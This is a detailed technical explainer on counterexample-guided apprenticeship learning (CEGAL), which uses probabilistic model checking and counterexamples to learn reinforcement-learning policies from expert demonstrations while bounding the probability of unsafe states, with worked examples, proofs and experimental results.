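# Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning: Inverse Reinforcement Learning Guided by Probabilistic Model Checking

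## Why a policy learned from safe demonstrations can be unsafe

Safety-aware apprenticeship learning is a method for learning behaviour from an expert's demonstrations while keeping the probability of reaching an unsafe state under a stated limit. Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li of Boston University presented it at the 2018 Computer Aided Verification conference. The method combines two older techniques. Apprenticeship learning infers an expert's goal and derives a way of acting from that goal. Probabilistic model checking computes the chance that a system with random behaviour reaches a state it should not. Zhou and Li's algorithm, counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning (CEGAL), runs this check inside the learning loop.

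An expert can show how a task goes right, but showing how it goes wrong may mean crashing a vehicle. The learner therefore sees only successes. Zhou and Li found that it can learn an unsafe policy even when every demonstration was safe, and this is the problem they set out to solve.

### Learning a reward from an expert

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which models an environment as a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. Each state has a reward, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the computer searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

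Supplying the reward is often the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, choice of lane and more, and the two authors, both competent drivers, did not believe they could write down the weights. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards, from observed behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state:

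R(s) = ω·f(s), with ‖ω‖ ≤ 1

Here f(s) is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the state, and ω is the unknown list of weights. The limit on the norm of ω only fixes the scale, since doubling every weight would not change the best policy.

This assumption makes it possible to summarise a whole policy in one short vector, its feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[ f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + … | π ]

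Each component of μ(π) is the expected discounted sum of one feature under policy π. The reward at every step is ω·f(s), so ω factors out of the sum and the policy's expected total reward is ω·μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same expected total reward for any ω. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, can do as well as the expert without knowing the expert's weights.

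An approximate match is enough for an approximate guarantee. Suppose a learned policy π has feature expectations within distance ε of the expert's. Whatever the true weights ω* are, the difference in total reward is

|ω*·μ_E − ω*·μ(π)| = |ω*·(μ_E − μ(π))| ≤ ‖ω*‖ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ 1·ε

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, by which the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Suppose the two features are nearness to a goal and nearness to a cliff, and the expert's vector is (60, 5) and the learner's is (57, 9). The distance between these vectors is 5, so the two policies' total rewards differ by at most 5 under any admissible reward. The weights (0.6, −0.8) give a difference of exactly 5. This bound applies to total reward but does not directly limit how often the learner goes over the cliff.

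To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng start from a random one, compute its feature expectations, and then repeat a short loop. In each round the computer looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin:

δ = max over ω (‖ω‖ ≤ 1) of min over j of ω·(μ_E − μ(πⱼ))

If δ is at most ε, the loop ends. Otherwise the computer solves the MDP with the reward ω·f(s), adds the resulting policy to the collection, computes its feature expectations and repeats the loop. The vector ω points from the policies already found towards the expert, and finding it is the same optimisation that a support vector machine uses to separate two classes of points. Each new policy is the best possible one in that direction, so the collection gets closer to μ_E. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a number of rounds that grows with the number of features and with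 1/ε². The algorithm returns the set of policies, and the designer can inspect them and choose one, or mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run. Some mixture has feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

The proof covers only performance. Abbeel and Ng stated that the weights their algorithm finds need not be the expert's real ones. Their method also has no safety criterion beyond the expert's behavior. In a driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. One style was to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced it as readily as the careful style.

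### Checking a policy against a probability bound

Once a policy fixes the action in every state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to others with known probabilities. A model checker can then test precise statements about the chain, written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Lecture slides for PRISM, the model checker that Zhou and Li used, give a typical example: if someone sends a message, the probability of its delivery within 10 steps is at least 0.95.

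Zhou and Li's safety requirement has the form

P≤p* [ true U≤t unsafe ]

The U stands for "until". "A U≤t B" holds for a path if B becomes true within t steps and A is true at every step before that. Here A is "true", which places no condition on the earlier steps, so the bracketed part holds for every path that enters an unsafe state within t steps. The whole formula requires the total probability of these paths to be at most p*, the safety threshold.

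With no steps left, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 1 if the current state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. With one more step allowed, the probability for a safe state is the average of its successors' probabilities, weighted by the transition probabilities. Repeating this t times gives the probability of reaching an unsafe state within t steps from the start state. Unlike a simulation, this calculation covers every possible path, including the rare ones, but it depends on having the right transition probabilities.

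When the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds p*, it helps to know which paths are responsible. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) defines a counterexample as a set of paths, each ending at its first unsafe state, whose probabilities add up to more than p*. In conventional model checking, one bad run is often enough to refute a claim that something never happens, but a single run can refute a claim that something happens at most 15% of the time only if that run has a probability above 15%. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Since each path stops at its first unsafe state, none is the beginning of another, and the computer can add their probabilities without counting anything twice. A minimal counterexample has the fewest paths.

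Suppose a policy moves from the start state to the unsafe state with probability 0.12 and to a middle state with probability 0.4. From the middle state, it enters the unsafe state with probability 0.25. All other moves lead to permanent safety.

| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| start → unsafe | 0.12 |
| start → middle → unsafe | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| Total | 0.22 |

With p* = 0.15, the policy fails, and the minimal counterexample contains both paths because neither path's probability exceeds the threshold alone. With p* = 0.10, the direct path is a counterexample by itself, because its probability of 0.12 exceeds the threshold. The longer path is not, because its probability only equals the threshold. With p* = 0.25, the policy passes, so there is no counterexample.

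Real models have far more paths than this. Han and colleagues showed that finding the most probable bad path is a shortest-path problem on a graph, and that a program can build a minimal counterexample by listing the shortest paths in order until their total probability passes the threshold. They found that this list is typically very long. In one of their case studies, a protocol by which computers in a ring elect a leader, it grew doubly exponentially with the protocol's parameters. Zhou and Li use sets of paths as counterexamples, but partly for such reasons, some later work defines the term differently. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) defines a counterexample as a smallest part of the model in which the violation still occurs.

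### The grid-world failure

Zhou and Li illustrated the danger with an 8 by 8 grid. An agent must travel from the upper-left corner to the lower-right one, and some cells on the way are unsafe. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, but 20% of the time it moves at random regardless of the policy. Four features describe each cell. Each is a radial function that fades with the squared distance from its centre. The centres are the two cells with the highest true reward and the two with the lowest. The safety requirement limits the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps.

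The expert follows the best policy for the true reward, but because of the random moves, even this policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell. Zhou and Li gave the apprenticeship learning algorithm 10,000 of the expert's demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without touching an unsafe cell. The learned policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one.

The inferred reward is high around the goal, but it is about the same in the unsafe cells as in the harmless cells near them. Going round the unsafe cells therefore does not increase the total reward, and the policy that maximises it passes through them. Zhou and Li attribute this to the lack of negative examples. No demonstration included a visit to an unsafe cell and its consequences, so the data did not lead the algorithm to learn weights that give those cells a low reward.

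The demonstrations cannot have been an ordinary sample of the expert's behaviour. If each run has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell, the chance that 10,000 independent runs all avoid unsafe cells is 0.754 to the power of 10,000, or roughly 1 in 10¹²²⁶. Someone, or some filter in the program, must have kept the safe runs and discarded the rest. At that rate, collecting 10,000 safe runs would have meant discarding about 3,300 unsafe ones.

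This selection matters because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee assumes a fair sample. Their formula for how many demonstrations suffice gives about 4,060 for four features, 95% confidence and the settings in Zhou and Li's experiments (γ = 0.99, ε = 10), so 10,000 should have been plenty. But the average over safe runs, μ_safe, estimates the wrong quantity. The expert's true vector is a blend of its safe runs and of the runs that hit a hazard:

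μ_E = 0.754 μ_safe + 0.246 μ_hit

μ_safe differs from μ_E by 0.246(μ_safe − μ_hit), and more demonstrations of the same kind do not shrink that gap. There may even be no policy that can produce μ_safe, since μ_safe describes a world in which the random moves never carry the agent into danger.

An earlier version of the paper, a preprint with the same title (Zhou and Li, 2017), contains something close to a control experiment. Its grid had 30% random moves, so its figures are not comparable with the later ones. Zhou and Li first computed μ_E directly from the expert's policy, bad runs included, and apprenticeship learning accurately recovered that policy, with its 11.7% risk. When they used 10,000 successful demonstrations instead, the learned policy's risk rose to 98%. The features and algorithm were the same in both cases, which strongly suggests that the selection of demonstrations caused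 the increase. The comparison also rules out the explanation that four smooth features were too crude to represent the hazard.

A policy learned from safe demonstrations is not always unsafe. In the careful style of Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the two-minute demonstration contained no collisions, yet the algorithm learned a negative weight for collisions and a policy that almost never crashed. The likely reason is that collision was a separate feature. Any earlier policy in the loop that hit cars would have differed from the expert's collision score of zero, and the margin-widening step would have turned that difference into a penalty, so the learner's own bad policies served as negative examples. The grid has no feature that marks a cell as unsafe, only features for nearness to four centres, so a policy that crosses the hazard and one that skirts it can have similar feature scores.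 A designer who knows every hazard in advance could add a feature for each. That would help, but a weight in a reward does not guarantee that the probability of harm stays below a particular number.

Even a policy that copies the expert exactly can be unsafe. Zhou and Li point out that people may set or change the safety threshold after the learning is done. If they set it at 20%, the expert in the grid fails the requirement too, at 24.6%, and so would an exact copy. The learner therefore has to be given the requirement separately from the demonstrations. CEGAL does this by using the model checker's counterexamples as negative examples, which the expert never gave.

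## How counterexamples steer the learner

Zhou and Li start from an MDP without its reward function, a set of the expert's demonstrations and a PCTL specification Φ. The task is to find a policy π that satisfies Φ and has feature expectations within ε of the expert's:

‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ ε

"Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning" calls a policy that meets the second condition ε-close to the expert. Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that never leaves a harmless start cell is safe, and an exact copy of the expert is ε-close.

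Sometimes no policy both satisfies the safety condition Φ and stays within ε of the expert. When the expert is unsafe, as in the grid world at a threshold of 20%, every policy that closely resembles it may be unsafe too. Zhou and Li therefore keep the safety condition and relax the closeness condition. CEGAL looks for a policy that satisfies Φ and is as close to the expert as the search can find, even if the distance stays above ε. If no policy satisfies Φ, perhaps because random moves push every agent into danger too often, the relaxed problem has no solution either. A designer can check for this beforehand by computing the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state that any policy achieves, which is a standard calculation for an MDP.

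### The loop

CEGAL needs an initial policy π₀ that satisfies Φ, though this policy may be useless for the task. For the grid world, Zhou and Li suggest staying in the start cell. Where no safe policy is obvious, PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM that computes strategies, can find the safest one.

If π₀ happens to be ε-close to the expert, CEGAL returns it at once. Otherwise π₀ becomes the first member of a set of safe policies, and the program runs ordinary apprenticeship learning to get a first candidate. It then repeats four steps:

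1. PRISM computes the candidate's probability of reaching an unsafe state and compares it with p*.
2. If the candidate is safe and ε-close to the expert, CEGAL returns it. If it is safe but too far from the expert, it joins the set of safe policies.
3. If the candidate is unsafe, a second program, COMICS, generates a counterexample, which joins a set of counterexamples.
4. CEGAL uses both sets to choose new weights ω and solves the MDP with the reward ω·f(s). The resulting policy is the next candidate.

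The third step needs a separate program because PRISM reports a probability without the paths behind it. *The COMICS Tool* (Jansen, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2012) presents such a program, COMICS, which can produce a minimal set of paths or a "critical subsystem", a part of the Markov chain in which the probability of reaching an unsafe state still exceeds the threshold. Listing paths can be very slow. One of the paper's test models, an anonymity protocol with 3,515 states, had a total probability of 0.2346. Listing the paths took 6.58 seconds with a threshold of 0.15 but had not finished after two hours with a threshold of 0.23. At the higher threshold, COMICS found a critical subsystem in 0.38 seconds. To shorten the listing, Zhou and Li suggest giving the generator a threshold lower than p* so that it stops after the most probable paths.

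COMICS, as Jansen and colleagues described it, handles only requirements without a time limit, but the grid-world requirement covers 64 steps. Some of the paths COMICS returns might therefore reach an unsafe state only after the deadline. Zhou and Li do not explain how they dealt with this. One remedy is to add a step counter to every state, which would make the model about 65 times as large. A late path or a shortened list can at most make the counterexamples less informative. It cannot let an unsafe policy through, because PRISM alone decides whether a candidate passes.

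### The weighted objective

To learn from a counterexample c, the program has to describe it in the same terms as a policy, so it computes the feature expectations of the paths in c, written μ(c). This vector describes only unsafe paths. The unsafe policy's feature expectations would be a worse negative example because they average over all its paths, and most of those may look just like the expert's. Moving away from that average would also move the learner away from the expert.

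In each round, CEGAL chooses the weights that solve

max over ω (‖ω‖ ≤ 1) of min over π, π′, c of ω·[ k(μ_E − μ(π)) + (1 − k)(μ(π′) − μ(c)) ]

Here π and π′ range over the safe policies found so far, c ranges over the counterexamples, and k is the trade-off weight, between 0 and 1. The first difference is Abbeel and Ng's margin between the expert and the learner, and the second is a margin between the learner's safe policies and the counterexamples.

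The two policies π and π′ can differ because the formula minimizes each difference separately. The first difference is smallest for the safe policy with the highest reward. The second is smallest when the safe policy with the lowest reward is compared with the counterexample with the highest. Ideally, the expert has a higher reward than every safe policy, and every safe policy has a higher reward than any counterexample. One set of weights often cannot achieve both, and k determines how much each difference counts.

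At k = 1 the counterexamples have no effect and the formula is the same as in apprenticeship learning, except that it includes only safe policies. In Abbeel and Ng's loop, every new policy enters the collection and changes the next set of weights, but CEGAL never adds an unsafe candidate to its set of safe policies. If it only rejected the candidate, the next round would have the same inputs and could produce the same unsafe policy again. CEGAL therefore changes the weights by adding the counterexample and lowering k.

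### How the trade-off weight changes

CEGAL adjusts k as it goes. It keeps a lower bound for k, which starts at 0, and k itself starts at 1. After an unsafe candidate, k moves towards the lower bound:

new k = α × (lower bound) + (1 − α) × k

The step length α is between 0 and 1. Zhou and Li set it to 0.5, so k moves halfway each time. When a candidate is safe but not yet ε-close, the lower bound rises to the current k, and k returns to 1. The search stops when a candidate is unsafe and the gap between k and the lower bound is at most a small number σ. CEGAL then returns the safe policy nearest to the expert.

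Suppose, for example, that there are two features, nearness to a goal and nearness to a hazard. The expert's feature expectations are (6, 1), the initial safe policy stays put and has (0, 0), and the first unsafe candidate gives a counterexample with (6, 4). If the later safe policy and counterexample have the same feature expectations as the first ones, the weight vector points in the direction of k(6, 1) + (1 − k)(−6, −4), and the program scales it to length 1.

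| Round | k | Direction | Weights (goal, hazard) | Candidate | Lower bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (6, 1) | (0.986, 0.164) | unsafe | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0, −1.5) | (0, −1) | safe | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | (6, 1) | (0.986, 0.164) | unsafe | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | (3, −0.25) | (0.997, −0.083) | depends on the map | |

In round 1 the weights reward both features. The hazard gets a positive weight because the expert goes nearer to it than an agent that never moves. In round 2 the failing paths get as near to the goal as the expert does, so the two differences cancel in the goal feature and leave only the penalty for the hazard. The best policy for those weights gains nothing by moving, so the candidate is safe but useless. Because it is safe, the lower bound rises to 0.5 and k returns to 1, which leads to the same unsafe candidate as before. The next value of k is 0.75, which produces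 the first weights that favour the goal and penalise the hazard.

For these numbers, the goal has a positive weight only if k is above 0.5, and the hazard has a negative weight only if k is below 0.8. The useful values lie between these bounds, and the rule reaches one in round 4. Whether the resulting policy passes PRISM's check depends on the environment. With the direction (3, −0.25), a detour that lowers the hazard score by 3 increases the total reward only if it lowers the goal score by less than 0.25. If it lowers the goal score by more than that, the best policy still goes past the hazard, and PRISM may reject it. If it does, the next k is 0.625, which gives weights of about (0.864, −0.504) and a much stronger hazard penalty.

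The rule resembles a binary search and assumes that a higher k brings the learner closer to the expert while a lower k makes it safer. This is plausible, but the objective also changes whenever a new policy or counterexample joins its set, so a value of k that failed earlier might succeed later. The lower bound never falls, which can end the search early. If a candidate found at k = 1 is safe but not ε-close, the lower bound rises to 1 and k can no longer change. From then on, CEGAL is apprenticeship learning with a safety check, and the first unsafe candidate ends the run, even if a lower k and a new counterexample would have led to a better policy.

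### Why the output is safe

Zhou and Li prove that if π₀ satisfies Φ, then the policy CEGAL returns also satisfies Φ, and its feature expectations are no further from the expert's than those of π₀.

The proof covers each way the algorithm can end. If it returns π₀ immediately, both statements hold trivially. If it returns a candidate that has just passed the safety check and is ε-close to the expert, that candidate is safe. It is also closer to the expert than π₀, because CEGAL would have returned π₀ at the start if π₀ had been within ε. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the member of the safe set nearest to the expert. Every member either passed the check or is π₀, so the output is safe. Since the set includes π₀, the output cannot be further from the expert than π₀.

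This proof does not depend on the counterexamples, the weights or k, so it would still hold if the program drew its candidates at random and checked each one with PRISM. Safety comes from that check and from having a safe policy to fall back on. The counterexamples improve the chance of finding a safe policy that is also good at the task. If CEGAL finds none, it returns π₀, which Zhou and Li acknowledge as the worst case. They add that a policy that is both safe and ε-close may not exist.

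The second half of the theorem is also weaker than it may look, because a smaller distance from the expert does not always mean a higher reward. In the example above, suppose the true weights are (0.6, −0.8). Staying put has a reward of 0 and a distance of about 6.08 from the expert. A policy with feature expectations (6, 7) is closer, at a distance of 6, but its reward is −2. If it passed the safety check and the search found nothing else, CEGAL would return it instead of π₀.

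### When the search ends

Zhou and Li also argue that CEGAL always terminates. Each unsafe candidate between two safe ones multiplies the gap between k and the lower bound by 1 − α, so the gap soon falls to σ. In their experiments, σ is 0.00001 and α is 0.5. If no candidate is ever safe, k starts at 1 and halves each round, and the search ends in round 18 with π₀.

Each safe candidate that is not ε-close starts this process again from a higher lower bound. The number of restarts is limited because the lower bound can never exceed 1 and each rise has a minimum size. CEGAL reduces k only while the gap is larger than σ, so the gap after the reduction is still larger than (1 − α)σ. A safe candidate then raises the lower bound by at least that much, which is 0.000005 with these settings, so there can be at most 1/0.000005 = 200,000 rises. Adding up the reductions of k between them, as the formula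 in the proof does, gives a bound of about 3.2 million rounds. This bound is far too loose to predict how long a run will take. Zhou and Li set a cap of 50 rounds, and most of their runs ended sooner. They do not state which policy the program returns at the cap. If it returns the best member of the safe set, the theorem still applies, but if it returns the latest candidate, that policy might be unsafe.

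The argument has a gap once the lower bound reaches 1. Zhou and Li reason that CEGAL then behaves like apprenticeship learning, so the limit Abbeel and Ng proved on the number of rounds in their own loop also applies to CEGAL. But that loop ends when the margin δ falls to ε, at which point some mixture of the policies is close to the expert, while CEGAL requires a single policy to be close.

Suppose an environment forks into two safe corridors. The left one gives feature expectations of (10, 0) and the right one (0, 10), and the expert takes each half the time, which gives (5, 5). Abbeel and Ng's loop ends once it has found both policies, because an even mixture of the two matches the expert exactly and the margin is zero. Each policy alone is about 7.1 away from the expert. With ε = 1, CEGAL would keep finding one or the other, each safe but too far from the expert, until it reached the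 cap. Adding the test on the margin would fix this.

### The origin in program synthesis

Zhou and Li took the pairing of a learner with a verifier from counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a technique for writing programs automatically. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues introduced the technique in 2006 in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*. In their system, a programmer writes a program with holes and a slow but obviously correct version as the specification, and the computer fills the holes with constants.

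One of their examples isolates the rightmost 0 in a binary number, so that 10100111 gives 00001000. The incomplete program is

~(x + ??) & (x + ??)

where ~ flips every bit, & keeps the bits that are 1 on both sides, and each ?? is a hole. The system picks an input at random and looks for constants that give the right output for it. Suppose the input is 0000, for which the right output is 0001. The constants 2 and 1 work. A second solver then searches for an input on which the completed program is wrong, and finds 0001, where the output is 0000 and should be 0010. The first solver now has to satisfy both inputs, which rules out 2 and 1 for good. The constants 0 and 1 satisfy both, and the verifier finds no further error.

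The loop must end because there are finitely many inputs and each can serve as a counterexample only once. It usually ends long before every input has been used. For a program that counts the 1s in a 16-bit number, Solar-Lezama and colleagues needed 21 rounds, although there are 65,536 possible inputs.

CEGAL keeps this division of labour but uses counterexamples much more loosely. In program synthesis, a counterexample is a hard constraint that every later candidate must satisfy, whereas in CEGAL it is one term in a weighted sum. That term disappears at k = 1, which is why the same unsafe policy could return in round 3 of the example. Because a counterexample does not eliminate any policy, CEGAL needs the limit σ to guarantee termination, even though only finitely many policies assign one action to each state.

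The kind of requirement partly explains this difference. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) defines a specification as a set of acceptable programs, since some properties, such as certain security policies, cannot be expressed as a set of allowed runs. A limit on the probability of reaching unsafe states is another such property. It allows some paths into those states, so banning every path in a counterexample would be stricter than the specification.

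CEGAL's goal also differs from that of formal synthesis. Jha and Seshia contrast formal synthesis, which aims to satisfy a specification exactly, with ordinary machine learning, which tolerates some error and optimises a cost. CEGAL combines the two by treating safety as an exact requirement and closeness to the expert as something to optimise. A synthesiser can stop at the first correct program, whereas CEGAL starts with a safe policy, π₀, and uses its iterations to look for a safe policy closer to the expert.

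## What the experiments show and what the guarantee covers

Zhou and Li tested CEGAL on the grid world and on two control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a library of simulated environments for reinforcement learning. Every policy they report met its safety threshold on the model that PRISM checked. Their theorem already guarantees this, so the experiments mainly test how useful the safe policies are.

### The grid world

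In the 8 by 8 grid, plain apprenticeship learning had produced a policy with an 82.6% risk. CEGAL found one with a 19.0% risk with the threshold set at 20%, and one with a 4.2% risk with the threshold set at 5%. Both are safer than the expert, whose risk was 24.6%. At the 20% threshold, the inferred reward is high around the goal and low in the unsafe cells, so CEGAL learned a distinction that the demonstrations lacked. Zhou and Li do not report how often or how quickly these policies reach the goal. This omission matters because an agent that never leaves the start cell would also pass the check.

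They used larger grids to measure the running time of one round on a desktop computer, in seconds:

| States | Finding the policy | Feature expectations | PRISM check | Counterexample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.39 | 0.014 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 0.014 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 3.12 | 0.035 | 3.3 |
| 4,096 | 6.52 | 25.88 | 22.88 | 1.59 | 56.9 |

The last step multiplies the number of states by 4 and the time by 17. At 4,096 states, a run of 50 rounds would take about 47 minutes. Computing the feature expectations takes more than 300 times as long after that step. Solving the linear equations directly should take only about 64 times as long, so part of the slowdown probably comes from the Python prototype.

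### Cart-pole

In the cart-pole task, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top for up to 200 steps. Zhou and Li define a state as unsafe if the pole leans at least 20 degrees to one side while the cart is at least 0.3 units from the centre on the same side. In all 2,000 demonstrations, the pole stayed up for 200 steps and the cart never entered an unsafe state. The initial policy is the safest one PRISM-games could find, and it lets the pole fall before the cart has moved far.

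| Policy | Risk on the model | Average steps | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning | 49.1% | 165 | 2 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 | – |
| CEGAL, p* = 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 10 |
| CEGAL, p* = 25% | 9.3% | 136 | 14 |
| CEGAL, p* = 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 10 |
| CEGAL, p* = 15% | 6.9% | 118 | 22 |
| CEGAL, p* = 10% | 7.2% | 136 | 22 |
| CEGAL, p* = 5% | 0.04% | 83 | 50 |

Zhou and Li call the performance at safety thresholds from 30% down to 10% comparable to that of apprenticeship learning. The pole stays up for 18% to 28% fewer steps, a moderate loss given that the risk falls from 49.1% to between 6.9% and 17.2%.

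At the same risk, CEGAL's search finds a policy that performs better than a random mix of the apprenticeship policy and the safest one. Suppose the agent picks one of those two policies at random at the start of each run. To get the risk down to 7.2%, it can use the apprenticeship policy in only 15% of runs, and the pole then stays up for 31 steps on average. CEGAL's policy with the same risk averages 136 steps.

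However, CEGAL does not always return the best policy that the threshold allows. The policy found at 10% is safer than the one found at 30% and lasts 15 steps longer, and it would also have met the 30% threshold. This is probably partly because CEGAL stops at the first safe candidate within ε of the expert. Here ε is 10, on a scale where a feature that always equals 1 has a discounted sum of 100, so a better policy can also be within ε. CEGAL also measures closeness in features, and a policy closer to the expert in features need not last longer. A designer who can tolerate a 30% risk should therefore also run the search at several lower thresholds and compare the results.

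The rows for 30% and 20% almost certainly describe the same policy, so it is odd that the 25% run ended with a different one. A candidate that passes at 20% also passes at 25%, and one that fails at 30% also fails at 25%. If the 30% and 20% runs went through the same candidates, the 25% run should have too. The threshold also determines how many paths a counterexample must contain, so the counterexamples may have differed between runs, or the difference may be partly due to chance. One result per threshold is not enough to tell.

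Zhou and Li attribute the drop to 83 steps at p* = 5% to the tight threshold, which restricts what the agent can do. But the policy's risk is 0.04%, less than a hundredth of the limit, and the run had used all 50 rounds. With more rounds, the algorithm might have found a policy that made better use of the permitted risk.

### Mountain-car

In the mountain-car task, a car in a valley has 66 steps to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so the car must first back up the left-hand hill to gain momentum. Zhou and Li added a speed limit of 0.04 within 0.1 of either edge. The expert never broke this limit in the 2,000 demonstrations and needed 40 steps on average.

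| Policy | Risk on the model | Average steps | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning | 69.2% | 54 | 50 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | never arrives | – |
| CEGAL, p* = 60% | 43.4% | 57 | 9 |
| CEGAL, p* = 50% | 47.2% | 55 | 17 |
| CEGAL, p* = 40% | 29.3% | 61 | 26 |
| CEGAL, p* = 30% | 18.9% | 64 | 17 |
| CEGAL, p* = 20% | 4.9% | never arrives | 40 |

In this experiment, apprenticeship learning never came within ε of the expert, and its car sped all the way up the left-hand hill. CEGAL's cars were slower at lower thresholds, except for a small reversal between 60% and 50%. At 20%, the car never reached the top in time, although its 4.9% risk was about a quarter of what the threshold allowed.

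The car can reach the top quickly without breaking the limit. The simulator is deterministic apart from the starting position, so each demonstration proves this for the position it starts from. CEGAL found no policy that came close. The search may have missed such a policy, or the finite model of the valley may have been too coarse to represent one, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

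### The missing comparison

The experiments compare CEGAL only with plain apprenticeship learning and the safest policy, so they don't show what the counterexamples contribute. Since safety comes from PRISM's check, a simpler baseline could run apprenticeship learning, check every policy it produces, and return the safe one closest to the expert. A second baseline could keep CEGAL's changing trade-off weight but move away from the average features of the unsafe policy instead of the features of its failing paths. If either did as well as CEGAL, generating counterexamples would be unnecessary.

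Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, ran a comparison of this kind for a different method. Their policies are sets of decision trees whose outputs add up to a score for each action. A program searches for unsafe runs and finds the faults in them, the actions after which safety was no longer certain. It then changes the trees' outputs as little as possible so that the policy acts differently in those states. As a baseline, they blocked only the faulty actions in exactly those states. In one transport task, the original policy was unsafe from every starting state they tested. Blocking the faults reduced this to 95.3% of starting states, while changing the outputs reduced it to 1.2%, so the repair carried over to faults the program had never found. CEGAL's weights might generalise from counterexamples in the same way, but nobody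 has measured this in these tasks. Cascioli and colleagues require that no run ever fails and leave limits on the probability of failure to future work.

Results from a newer system raise the same doubt about feedback from a model checker. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had large language models write the weights of small neural-network policies directly, from a description of the environment and a PCTL requirement. The model checker Storm then computed the probability of meeting the requirement and reported any failure to the language model. In 23 of 24 runs, the network passed Storm's first check, so no feedback was needed. In the remaining run, an earlier correction step had raised the share of states with an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the safety requirement had fallen from 1 to 0.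 One round of feedback restored it. This run supports Zhou and Li's basic premise, because it shows that a policy can agree with a good one in almost every state and still fail.

### Risk on the model and risk in reality

CEGAL's guarantee applies to the MDP that PRISM checks. In the grid world, Zhou and Li defined the transition probabilities themselves, so the MDP describes the task exactly. In the two control tasks, they treated the dynamics as unknown and built the MDP from sampled data. They computed the risk on this MDP but measured the average steps in the simulator, over 5,000 runs per policy, so the two columns in each table describe different systems. They report no violation rate from the simulator, although counting violations in those runs would have measured a risk of around 7% to within about 0.7 percentage points.

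Small errors in a model add up over a long run. Suppose that in every state, the modelled probability of moving into any given set of states is wrong by at most η. Imagine the real process and the modelled one running side by side and making the same move whenever possible. At each step they part with probability at most η, so over t steps

|true risk − modelled risk| ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^t ≤ tη

Over cart-pole's 200 steps, an error of 0.001 per step can shift the risk by up to 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, or 0.18 by the tighter formula. The policy with a modelled risk of 7.2% could then have a true risk of about 25%. In this worst case, the model omits a small danger at nearly every step. In practice, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

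An accuracy of 0.001 is also hard to reach. Estimating a probability near one half that precisely, with 95% confidence, takes about 960,000 observations of one action in one state. The 2,000 cart-pole demonstrations contain 400,000 steps, none of which is in an unsafe state. Some error would remain even with more data, because a finite model groups many positions and speeds into a single state, but the cart's next move depends on its exact position and speed.

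One response is to look for a policy that works across a range of models. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) combines a logic solver, which selects the policy, with a probabilistic model checker, which analyses the resulting behaviour. The policies perform well even when the MDP's probabilities change within given limits, but someone still has to set those limits by deciding how wrong the model might be.

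*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) does not use probabilities. Its program, ReachECO, starts from a trained controller and known equations of motion and calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach. If this region overlaps the unsafe states, ReachECO looks for a different action just before the overlap. If none helps, it tries one step earlier. A solver then chooses one action for each part of the state space so that all the repairs are compatible, and the controller stays the same outside the repaired parts. In CEGAL, by contrast, a counterexample changes the reward and can alter the policy in every state.

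In one test, a simulated car had no unsafe runs in 1,000 trials, but its controller still failed verification. ReachECO made it pass in 42 seconds by changing the action in 39 small regions. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that these regions may have held rare dangers or may have been flagged only because the calculation is conservative. The 1,000 trials cannot settle which, since they are compatible with up to about a 0.3% chance of an unsafe run, at 95% confidence. ReachECO's proof covers every run from the chosen starting states, but it requires the equations describing the system to be correct, and the tests used systems with few variables.

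Even without equations, one can search for failures directly. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, use a statistical search to find conditions where a trained policy fails, then adjust the policy at those points. Their method needs no MDP, but a search that finds no more failures does not prove that none exist.

### The size of the model

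PRISM also needs a finite list of states, which grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each of cart-pole's four variables into 8 levels gives 4,096 states, the largest size in the running-time test. A system with seven variables, each divided into 8 levels, would have about 2.1 million.

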